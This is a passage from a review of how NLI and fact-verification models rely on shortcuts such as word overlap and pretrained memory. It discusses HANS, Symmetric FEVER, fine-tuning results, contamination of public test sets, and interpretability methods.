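| A man in the hypothesis, and a job in the premise that | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| mostly men do | 58.9% | 6.3% | 34.8% |
| mostly women do | 36.0% | 6.3% | 57.7% |

GPT-5.1 output "neutral" for only 6.3% of the pairs, so it recognised at most 19% of the neutral ones. No other cue had nearly as large an effect. Every five-cue pair has this cue, but a random three of the five cues include it only 60% of the time. The fall from three cues to five may therefore come largely from this cue appearing more often. Testing every combination of cues could separate its effect from that of the number of cues.

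The table also shows that about 23% of GPT-5.1's answers change from entailment to contradiction when the job changes from one that men mostly do to one that women mostly do. This is an error however one reads "he", because the correct label should not depend on a stereotype about the job.

Sun and colleagues tried four ways of correcting prompted models without retraining them. One, batch calibration, averages a model's label scores over many inputs to estimate the prompt's bias towards each label, then corrects for it. It raised the zero-shot score of Llama3.1-8B from 34.2% to 41.9% with five cues, but only from 65.5% to 66.0% on HANS. No method improved any HANS score by more than two points. Calibration changes how often a model gives each label, but a model that cannot tell two kinds of pair apart will still confuse them.

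A more direct remedy is to edit the cue and average the model's answers across the different versions of the input, as Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) do in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*. This suits a cue such as gender in a biography, but it would be harder to apply to word overlap because rewording a hypothesis can change its meaning.

### Fine-tuning a large model on SNLI

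A developer with labelled data may want to fine-tune a large model instead of prompting it. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 10,000 SNLI pairs, less than 2% of the dataset, and averaged the results of five training runs. They tested the models on SNLI and on two groups of out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets. The harder group includes the three rounds of ANLI, and the easier group includes MNLI and an NLI version of FEVER. They did not test on HANS or Symmetric FEVER.

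| Model | SNLI | Harder OOD sets | Easier OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 85.0% | 64.8% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 92.5% | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, prompted | 82.4% | 76.9% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, fine-tuned | 92.6% | 65.9% | 81.4% |

Gemini gained ten points on SNLI and lost eleven on the harder sets. Brown and colleagues had warned in 2020 that fine-tuning on a narrow dataset could have this effect. A set counts as harder if the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on it. Because this definition selects sets on which GPT-4o-mini did badly after fine-tuning, it may exaggerate that model's loss. This is less of a concern for Gemini, which lost more and whose scores were not used to group the sets.

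The fine-tuned language models still did much better on the harder sets than encoders trained on all of SNLI. The best encoder, the larger DeBERTa, scored 48.4% on these sets, although it had the highest SNLI score of any model, at 93.1%. Stacey and colleagues conclude that encoders are no longer suitable baselines for research on robustness. If so, most published gains on HANS and Symmetric FEVER are improvements on outdated baselines. However, the encoders were trained on 55 times as much SNLI data, which may have made them rely more on its cues, and the language models may have seen some of the OOD sets in pretraining.

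Companies that offer these models through an interface do not let customers change the loss function, so customers cannot use most of the debiasing methods described earlier. Stacey and colleagues therefore kept the training set at 10,000 pairs and replaced up to 500 pairs per label.

| GPT-4o-mini, pairs replaced with | Harder OOD sets | Easier OOD sets |
|---|---|---|
| None replaced | 59.6% | 79.6% |
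| Random SNLI pairs | 59.5% | 79.2% |
| Pairs the fine-tuned model gets wrong | 59.4% | 78.6% |
| Pairs the model itself rates as difficult | 60.5% | 79.9% |
| Several hypotheses joined into one | 60.8% | 78.9% |
| Pairs the fine-tuned model is least certain about | 61.1% | 80.3% |
| Short, simple generated pairs | 58.8% | 83.3% |
| Long, complex generated pairs | 60.9% | 82.2% |

Choosing uncertain pairs worked best among the methods that use existing data, but the gain of about 1.5 points was statistically significant only with 20 trained models instead of five. Choosing pairs that the model misclassified did not help, probably because many of them had wrong labels. In a manual check of 50 pairs per method, 54% of the misclassified pairs seemed to have the wrong label, compared with 24% of the uncertain pairs and 4% of ordinary SNLI pairs.

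A model that follows the overlap heuristic, one of those HANS tests, is confidently wrong about pairs that swap subject and object. A search for uncertain pairs would miss these, while a search for errors would find them among many mislabelled pairs.

Before fine-tuning, the model wrote the generated pairs and labelled each one eight times. Stacey and colleagues kept only the pairs whose eight labels all agreed. Long, complex pairs raised Gemini's score on the harder sets from 65.9% to 68.7%, recovering about a quarter of the points lost in fine-tuning. Similar pairs lowered the score of a third model, Command R, from 59.5% to 58.2%, although GPT-4o-mini had written the pairs in that case. With every method the researchers tried, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini still scored lower on the harder sets than they had with prompting alone.

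### Verdicts from memory

None of these papers uses Symmetric FEVER. In fact verification, large models can also reach a verdict from facts learned in pretraining instead of from the evidence, which was only a small problem with the encoders. A claim-only classifier from 2019 did without the evidence by learning from FEVER's labels that "did not" suggests a refuted claim. A prompted model has no such labels to learn from, but it may have learned in pretraining that Magic Johnson played for the Lakers.

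Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, measured how often a model reaches a verdict in this way. They gave 500 real-world claims from the AVeriTeC dataset, without any evidence, to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They then compared its answers with those of a system that also used Llama 3.1 but retrieved evidence.

| Verdict | Without evidence | With retrieved evidence |
|---|---|---|
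| Supported | 99 | 142 |
| Refuted | 133 | 334 |
| Not enough evidence | 235 | 12 |
| Conflicting evidence | 33 | 12 |

The model was given no evidence, so the correct answer was always "not enough evidence". It gave that answer for 47% of the claims and labelled another 46% supported or refuted.

The two sets of verdicts agreed on 31.2% of the claims. Most of the disagreement came from the 235 claims that the model left open. When the model called a claim refuted from memory, the full system agreed 81% of the time, against 67% by chance, since the full system called 67% of all claims refuted. For supported claims, the published percentages imply agreement of 38%, against 28% by chance. The model's verdicts from memory therefore gave some information about the full system's verdicts, but not much. Agreement also doesn't measure accuracy, because the full system makes mistakes.

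This experiment shows that a model can answer without evidence, but not whether it ignores evidence it receives. A second experiment addresses that question more directly. The full system first prompts Llama 3.1 to write an imaginary fact-checking article, then searches for real sentences that resemble it. Bakke and Heggelund prompted the model to write articles that supported the claim, opposed it or gave both sides. About half of the retrieved evidence changed with the prompt, yet the final verdicts stayed much the same. The evidence shared by all versions may have been enough to settle most claims. The verdicts may also have depended less on the evidence than intended. The model sometimes refused to write a supporting article for a claim it treated as false, so its memory can also affect which evidence the system finds.

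Symmetric FEVER could distinguish these possibilities because half of its evidence contradicts what a model is likely to remember. If the original evidence is true, a model that answers from memory gets the same pairs right as a claim-only rule that labels every original pair correctly. A model that answered from memory in 30% of the sets of four and followed the evidence in the rest would score 80% on version 1 and 85% over complete sets. The score alone cannot show whether a model relied on memory or on a cue such as "did not". Giving the model the claims without evidence, as Bakke and Heggelund did, would show which claims it can answer from memory.

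The two problems also need different remedies. Balancing or reweighting the words in FEVER claims weakens a cue that a model learns from FEVER, but it doesn't change what the model knows about basketball. A developer may want to keep that knowledge and have the model follow the evidence when the evidence contradicts it.

### Test sets that have been public since 2019

Both test sets have been online, with their labels, since 2019. A model that trained on a copy could score well without having a better rule. If a model had memorised the labels of 52.4% of the HANS pairs and guessed the rest, it would score

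0.524 + 0.476 × 0.5 = 76.2%,

the same as Qwen3-235B. There is no sign that this happened, but the overall score cannot exclude it.

Madaan and colleagues searched the training text of the two models they had pretrained for sequences of eight tokens that also occur in the test items. They found little or no overlap with HANS. This is reassuring about those two models, but the finding does not extend to models whose developers keep the training text private. The method could also miss a copy of HANS that stored the premise and hypothesis apart. A HANS sentence such as "The judge thanked the tourists" has only five words, so a match of eight tokens would usually have to run from the premise into the hypothesis.

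A language model's answer about whether it has seen a dataset is not good evidence, because the model can produce a plausible statement about its training data without any record of that data. Mueller and colleagues asked the GPT models whether they had seen the sentence-rewriting data used in their paper, and the responses did not indicate that they had. Google's Bard, which was not part of the experiment, generated a response stating that it had seen datasets such as HANS.

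For HANS, similar sentences in the training data may matter more than exact copies. Tu and colleagues found that fine-tuned models quickly reached 100% on HANS after training on examples from it. For seven years, papers, tutorials and other datasets have repeated its constructions and explained why "The doctor near the actor danced" does not mean that the actor danced. A language model could learn the 30 subcases from such text without seeing any test pairs, and a search for copied sequences would not detect this.

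Putting new words into the HANS templates would prevent a model from relying on memorised sentence pairs, but it might still have memorised the constructions. A stricter test needs constructions that HANS lacks, such as the comparatives on which McCoy and colleagues tested their retrained BERT. For fact verification, researchers could use Wikipedia edits made after a model's training data ends. The new sentences and their labels could not have been in that data, and wherever an edit changed a fact, what the model learned in training would favour the old answer.

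## What a low or a high score shows about the rule a model learned

A high HANS score is ambiguous, because a model that had learned the 30 constructions from text about them could score the same as one that compares meanings. A low score is ambiguous too. In their results, McCoy and colleagues call BERT's behaviour consistent with the heuristics, but in their abstract they suggest that the models "have indeed adopted these heuristics", which is a stronger claim and needs more evidence.

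### From errors to a heuristic

A model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic outputs "entailment" for every HANS pair. BERT did so for nearly all of the entailed pairs and 88% of the non-entailed pairs, so it probably follows the heuristic or something close to it.

The last step is an inference, because other rules could produce the same outputs. How far the result favours the heuristic over a rival depends on how well each predicts it:

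odds after = odds before × P(result | heuristic) / P(result | rival).

Suppose two other explanations of BERT's HANS result were each as probable as the heuristic before the test. Using invented numbers, the result has a probability of 0.8 if BERT follows the heuristic, 0.001 if it guesses when sentences are unfamiliar, and 0.8 if it outputs "entailment" for every short, plain sentence. After the result, the heuristic is 800 times as probable as guessing, but only as probable as the short-sentence rule. More HANS pairs would not help distinguish the heuristic from that rule, because BERT would give the same answers under both.

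McCoy and colleagues chose the heuristics before testing the models. This makes a match between the heuristics and the models' errors better evidence, because anyone who looks through enough candidate rules after seeing the errors will find one that fits.

### Rival explanations

Unfamiliar sentences alone probably don't explain BERT's failure on HANS. HANS sentences are unlike those in MNLI, but that should cause errors under both labels, and BERT made hardly any on the entailed pairs, which come from equally artificial templates. Unfamiliarity may still have contributed if BERT outputs "entailment" whenever it detects no difference between the texts, because it may miss more differences in unfamiliar sentences.

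Lowering the overlap can help separate this default from the overlap heuristic. McCoy and colleagues describe a 2018 test in which Naik and colleagues added "and true is true" to MNLI hypotheses, which lowers the overlap without changing the correct label. The results gave evidence of an overlap heuristic. But the typos that Bhargava and colleagues added also lowered the overlap, and BERT then seemed to output "entailment" more often. These results are hard to reconcile. They may differ because BERT treats an odd extra phrase as a difference between the two sentences, whereas a typo makes an existing difference harder to detect.

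A cleaner test would keep the HANS templates but change one word of the hypothesis. For example, "The judge thanked the tourist" does not entail "The judge thanked the farmer". A model that predicts entailment only when every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise would get this right, unlike a model that outputs "entailment" for every short sentence.

Garden-path sentences are hard for people too, but they make up only three of the 15 non-entailed constructions. Readers may also disagree about some labels, for instance whether "The actor was helped by the judge" contradicts "The actor helped the judge" or is neutral, but neither label is entailment, so the disagreement has no effect once the two are merged.

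Only a disagreement about what counts as entailment could affect the score. A trusting reader might accept that the lawyer saw the banker because the tourists said so, or that something happened because it "probably" did. The table shows BERT's average accuracy without the disputed constructions.

| Non-entailed constructions left out | BERT's accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| The three garden-path constructions | 14% |
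| Clauses after "said that", and "probably" sentences | 12% |
| All five | 14% |

Merging the labels cannot explain the low score either. Two of the three MNLI labels count as "non-entailment", so a model is more likely to give that answer by chance.

The crowd workers made about as many errors on entailed pairs as on non-entailed ones, so the HANS sentences do not bias readers in general towards answering "entailment". Finding HANS difficult is therefore not enough to produce BERT's errors, though BERT could still have its own tendency to answer "entailment" by default.

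### Three conclusions of different strength

The weakest conclusion from a low score is that the model fails on these items, which requires only correct labels and enough items. Extending that conclusion from one trained copy to BERT in general also requires repeated runs, because one copy scored 0% on subject-object swaps while others scored up to 66%.

To conclude that a model applies a particular heuristic, researchers also have to exclude other rules that predict the same errors. Finding a cue in the training data does not show that the model uses it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Srikanth and Rudinger in which models trained with both the premise and the hypothesis did not necessarily rely on the cues that a hypothesis-only model uses. For BERT on HANS, there is good evidence for something like the overlap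 heuristic, but BERT did not follow it strictly, since it correctly labelled half of the pairs with a clause after "if" or "unless".

The strongest conclusion, that the model has not learned the task, also requires explaining its successes. McCoy and colleagues suggest that high scores on NLI test sets may come from invalid heuristics "rather than deeper understanding of language". But they count only 2,419 pairs with full overlap among the 392,702 MNLI training pairs, or 0.6%. The strict overlap heuristic therefore applies to too few pairs to be the main reason why BERT scores 84% on MNLI.

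A looser version, in which more shared words make entailment more likely, could explain more of that score. Cues in the hypothesis, which alone give about 55%, could also explain more of it. To get the remaining examples right, BERT must still compare the two texts in some way. HANS shows that this comparison often fails when only word order or grammar settles the label. That is a serious gap, but it doesn't establish that BERT has not learned NLI.

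### High scores and narrower rules

A high score is stronger evidence against a heuristic than a low score is for it. A model that scores 90% on the non-entailed pairs cannot be following the overlap heuristic on them, since following it would give a score of 0%. But the score does not show which rule the model follows instead.

A program that stored 30 sentence patterns with a label for each would score 100% on HANS but could not label any other kind of sentence pair. A trained network can learn something similar on a smaller scale. BERT seems to have done this with passives when the pairs added to its training data included them with only one label.

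An MNLI pair that McCoy and colleagues list as an exception to the heuristics shows how a rule fitted to HANS could fail. In one HANS construction, a sentence stays true when the verb's object is removed, so "The author read the book" entails "The author read". In the MNLI pair, the premise is that Enron executives were free to exercise their stock options, and the hypothesis is that they "were free to exercise". Without its object, "exercise" means something else. A model that had learned from HANS-like pairs that objects can be dropped would wrongly label this pair as entailment.

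In the other pair, the premise is "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and the hypothesis is "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency". No HANS template has this form, so success on HANS gives little reason to expect a model to label this pair correctly. Results on constructions left out of training, such as the comparatives, are better evidence that a model has learned a general rule.

### What the data leave undecided

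We can call a learned rule wrong only if we know which rule was intended. The MNLI writers had instructions, but BERT was fine-tuned only on the resulting sentence pairs and labels, which fit several rules almost equally well.

Suppose a model could treat each of the 15 non-entailed HANS constructions as entailed or not, with hardly any effect on its MNLI score. It could then learn any of 2¹⁵ = 32,768 rules, only one of which is right about all 15. Real models do not make these choices independently, because some constructions resemble each other. But *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) suggests that training leaves many choices open. It compared models on HANS and other stress tests, each targeting a particular weakness. Changing the random seed for pretraining produced systematic differences on many of these tests. Scores on different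 tests were usually only weakly correlated, except for some pairs aimed at the same weakness.

McCoy and colleagues attribute BERT's errors mainly to the training data, because BERT and ESIM both reached 100% on HANS after training on similar pairs. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes a similar case in image recognition. Many networks label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant, while people call it a cat. When researchers trained networks on images in which texture no longer predicted the object, the networks learned to use shape.

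The opposing view is that a better learner would not need such help. McCoy and colleagues point to a 2018 experiment on forming questions, in which several architectures trained on the same data did well on an ordinary test but failed in different ways on a shifted one. The data alone cannot explain those differences. People also don't need labelled examples of swaps to recognise that "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor".

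For BERT, both views can be right, because changing either the data or the learner could prevent the error. About 400 swapped sentences were enough to correct the errors on swaps, so the data is easier to change. DA is a clearer case of a limited learner because it has no access to word order.

### Fair comparisons with people

Firestone separates what a system knows, its competence, from what it does in a particular test, its performance. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. Changing the test revealed knowledge that their ordinary behaviour did not show. Changing the test can also confirm a difference in competence. Researchers taught the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky sign language because a chimpanzee's vocal tract may be unsuited to speech. He learned some signs but not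 the grammar.

To compare machines with people, Firestone recommends giving machines human limitations, giving people machine limitations, or adapting the task to each. In one experiment, people saw noise patterns that an image classifier labels as objects such as a crossword puzzle. When they had to choose from the classifier's labels, they agreed with it more often than chance. Part of the apparent difference between people and machine arose because the classifier could not answer "none of these".

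The human comparison on HANS was similarly uneven, because the workers had instructions in English, while BERT had to work out the task from MNLI pairs. A closer comparison would teach people three meaningless labels from MNLI pairs alone and then test them on HANS. They would probably still reject a subject-object swap, but the experiment would measure how much their accuracy depends on having the task explained.

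Retraining BERT on HANS-like pairs teaches the model something new, whereas researchers can change how they test a prompted model without changing its weights. For example, text-davinci-002 scored far lower on the non-entailed constituent pairs when Mueller and colleagues asked it for grammatical descriptions. The lower score cannot reflect missing knowledge, because the same weights produced the higher one. A poor result with a single prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model has not learned the task.

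Human competence is easy to overrate. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring other systems against an inflated view of human ability. On HANS, three linguists scored 97%, while crowd workers scored 76%, even after careless workers were excluded. A model that scores 80% is therefore well below the linguists but slightly above the crowd workers.

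Some failures remain after such adjustments. Firestone cites an experiment in which nine image-recognition networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one of these problems, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. Because the task was simple and people and networks chose between the same two answers, he considers this good evidence for a real difference in ability.

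### When tests disagree

A model that improves on one shifted test may not improve on another, which suggests that these tests do not all measure the same ability to generalise. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) tracked models' scores on many NLI tests during training. Scores on SNLI and the two halves of MNLI rose and fell together, with rank correlations above 0.95. Correlations between other pairs of tests were low, particularly between MNLI or SNLI and some of the stress tests.

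They also measured why scores on tests such as HANS vary so much between runs. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a model gets pair i right and 0 if it does not. For a test with N pairs,

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σᵢ﹤ⱼ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ).

The first term is what the variance would be if each answer changed independently. The second is large when the answers to many pairs change together. Dividing the first term by the total variance and multiplying by N gives an equivalent number of independent pairs.

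| BERT, ten runs | Standard deviation of accuracy | If answers varied independently | Pairs in the test | Equivalent independent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, familiar genres | 0.24 points | 0.18 points | 9,815 | about 5,500 |
| HANS | 1.51 points | 0.10 points | 30,000 | about 130 |

By this measure, the 30,000 HANS pairs give about as much information about a training method as 130 unrelated pairs would. Zhou and colleagues attribute the correlation between answers to the similarity of the sentences, and their plot of HANS shows blocks that match its templates. They warn that a model can solve a single pattern in such a test without mastering the wider ability.

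The two most closely linked HANS examples come from different templates:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Though the author encouraged the lawyer, the tourist waited. | The author encouraged the lawyer. | entailed |
| The lawyer thought that the senators supported the manager. | The senators supported the manager. | not entailed |

The covariance between the two answers, 0.278, is the highest possible for ten runs (2.5/9), so BERT seems to have got both right in five runs and both wrong in the other five. The constituent heuristic would get exactly one right in every run, so something else linked the answers.

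Choosing the best checkpoint on 80% of HANS and testing it on the rest raised the average score from 61.6% to 64.3%, but the standard deviation hardly changed (1.57 and 1.51 points). Zhou and colleagues recommend more varied tests, and *ConjNLI* (2020) follows their advice with a more varied set of sentences containing conjunctions. RoBERTa's accuracy on this set had a standard deviation of only 0.59 points over ten runs.

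Scores on different tests might also rise together just because better models do better on everything. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) removed this effect in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*. They fine-tuned models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on up to 128 pairs from SNLI or MNLI and tested checkpoints throughout training. For each shifted test, they estimated a checkpoint's expected score from its in-distribution accuracy and subtracted that from its actual score. For example, a checkpoint expected to score 60% on HANS that scores 64% has a difference of +4 points. The partial correlation between two tests measures whether these differences rise and fall together.

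For the same two tests, this correlation could be positive for one model and negative for another, with no clear trend by model size or training set. Good results on one test are therefore a poor guide to results on another. The evidence about HANS is limited, though, because the models' average HANS scores at their best in-distribution checkpoints were only 51% to 67%. When a model scores near chance, much of the difference from its expected score may be noise.

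These experiments compare tests with each other, but in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared tests with a separate measure of how much question-answering models rely on cues. The models were trained on SQuAD, where each answer is a passage from a given text. The researchers split SQuAD's validation questions by whether a known shortcut, such as choosing text near words from the question, gives the answer. They measured a model's reliance on the shortcut as its relative loss of accuracy on questions where the shortcut fails.

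They then ranked the models by average reliance on five shortcuts and, separately, by accuracy on each test. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 to 1. If there are no ties, the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

| Test | τ with ranking by shortcut reliance | Model pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 91% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 88% |
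| NewsQA | 0.75 | 88% |
| SQuAD, in-distribution | 0.70 | 85% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 63% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 55% |

(The paper also gives slightly higher values for TriviaQA and AdversarialQA, 0.87 and 0.78.)

Ranking two models by their NaturalQuestions scores barely helps to show which relies less on shortcuts, and ranking them by their in-distribution scores works much better. One reason may be that the same shortcuts work on different datasets. Models trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on them about five times as much as a model trained on SQuAD. This cannot be the whole explanation, since TriviaQA was also the best test for ranking models.

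The finding applies less directly to HANS, which was designed so that known heuristics fail. Such heuristics may still work on tests that merely come from another source, like the five in this experiment. The measure of reliance on a shortcut may also reflect difficulty, because questions where the shortcut fails may be harder for other reasons.

### Looking inside the model

Two rules that give the same answers on a test may involve different computations. Lee and colleagues argue that inspecting these computations should be part of evaluation. Inspection could reveal a faulty rule even when the answers look right, and suggest new inputs on which the rule would fail. In NLI, researchers found the shortcuts by building special test sets, often after a lucky guess about what to look for. With reliable inspection, they might find shortcuts without guessing.

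They require an explanation of a model's mechanism to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Their ratings of four kinds of method show how far current work is from this standard:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders, which split internal vectors into many features | maybe | no | maybe |
| Concept bottlenecks, which base answers on concepts chosen by experts | yes | maybe | no |
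| Attention patterns, which show where a component takes information from | no | no | no |
| Probing internal vectors with simple classifiers | maybe | yes | maybe |

These ratings are judgements, not experimental results, but the underlying problem also appears in HANS. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on text in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that responds to every male doctor could represent either "doctor" or "male". Only new inputs, such as a female doctor or a man with another job, can separate the two explanations, so researchers still need shifted tests even when they can look inside a model.

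*The Heuristic Core* (2024) applies this kind of inspection to models trained on MNLI by comparing subnetworks, parts of a trained network that can do the task without the rest. The same nine attention heads appeared in every MNLI subnetwork, including those that did not generalise at all. Several of these heads linked words that appear in both the premise and the hypothesis, as a component that detects overlap would.

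The subnetworks that generalised also had these heads, so finding one does not show that a model follows the overlap heuristic. A model that checks who did what to whom also has to match the words in the two texts first. Intervening on the heads gives stronger evidence than observing where they attend. The paper also removed each head from the full model and measured the change in accuracy on ordinary and shifted data. If removing a head made a model output "entailment" less often when overlap was high and changed little else, that would be evidence that the model follows the heuristic. If the model also lost the ability to tell a passive sentence from the same sentence with the roles reversed, the head would be part of the comparison that the task requires.
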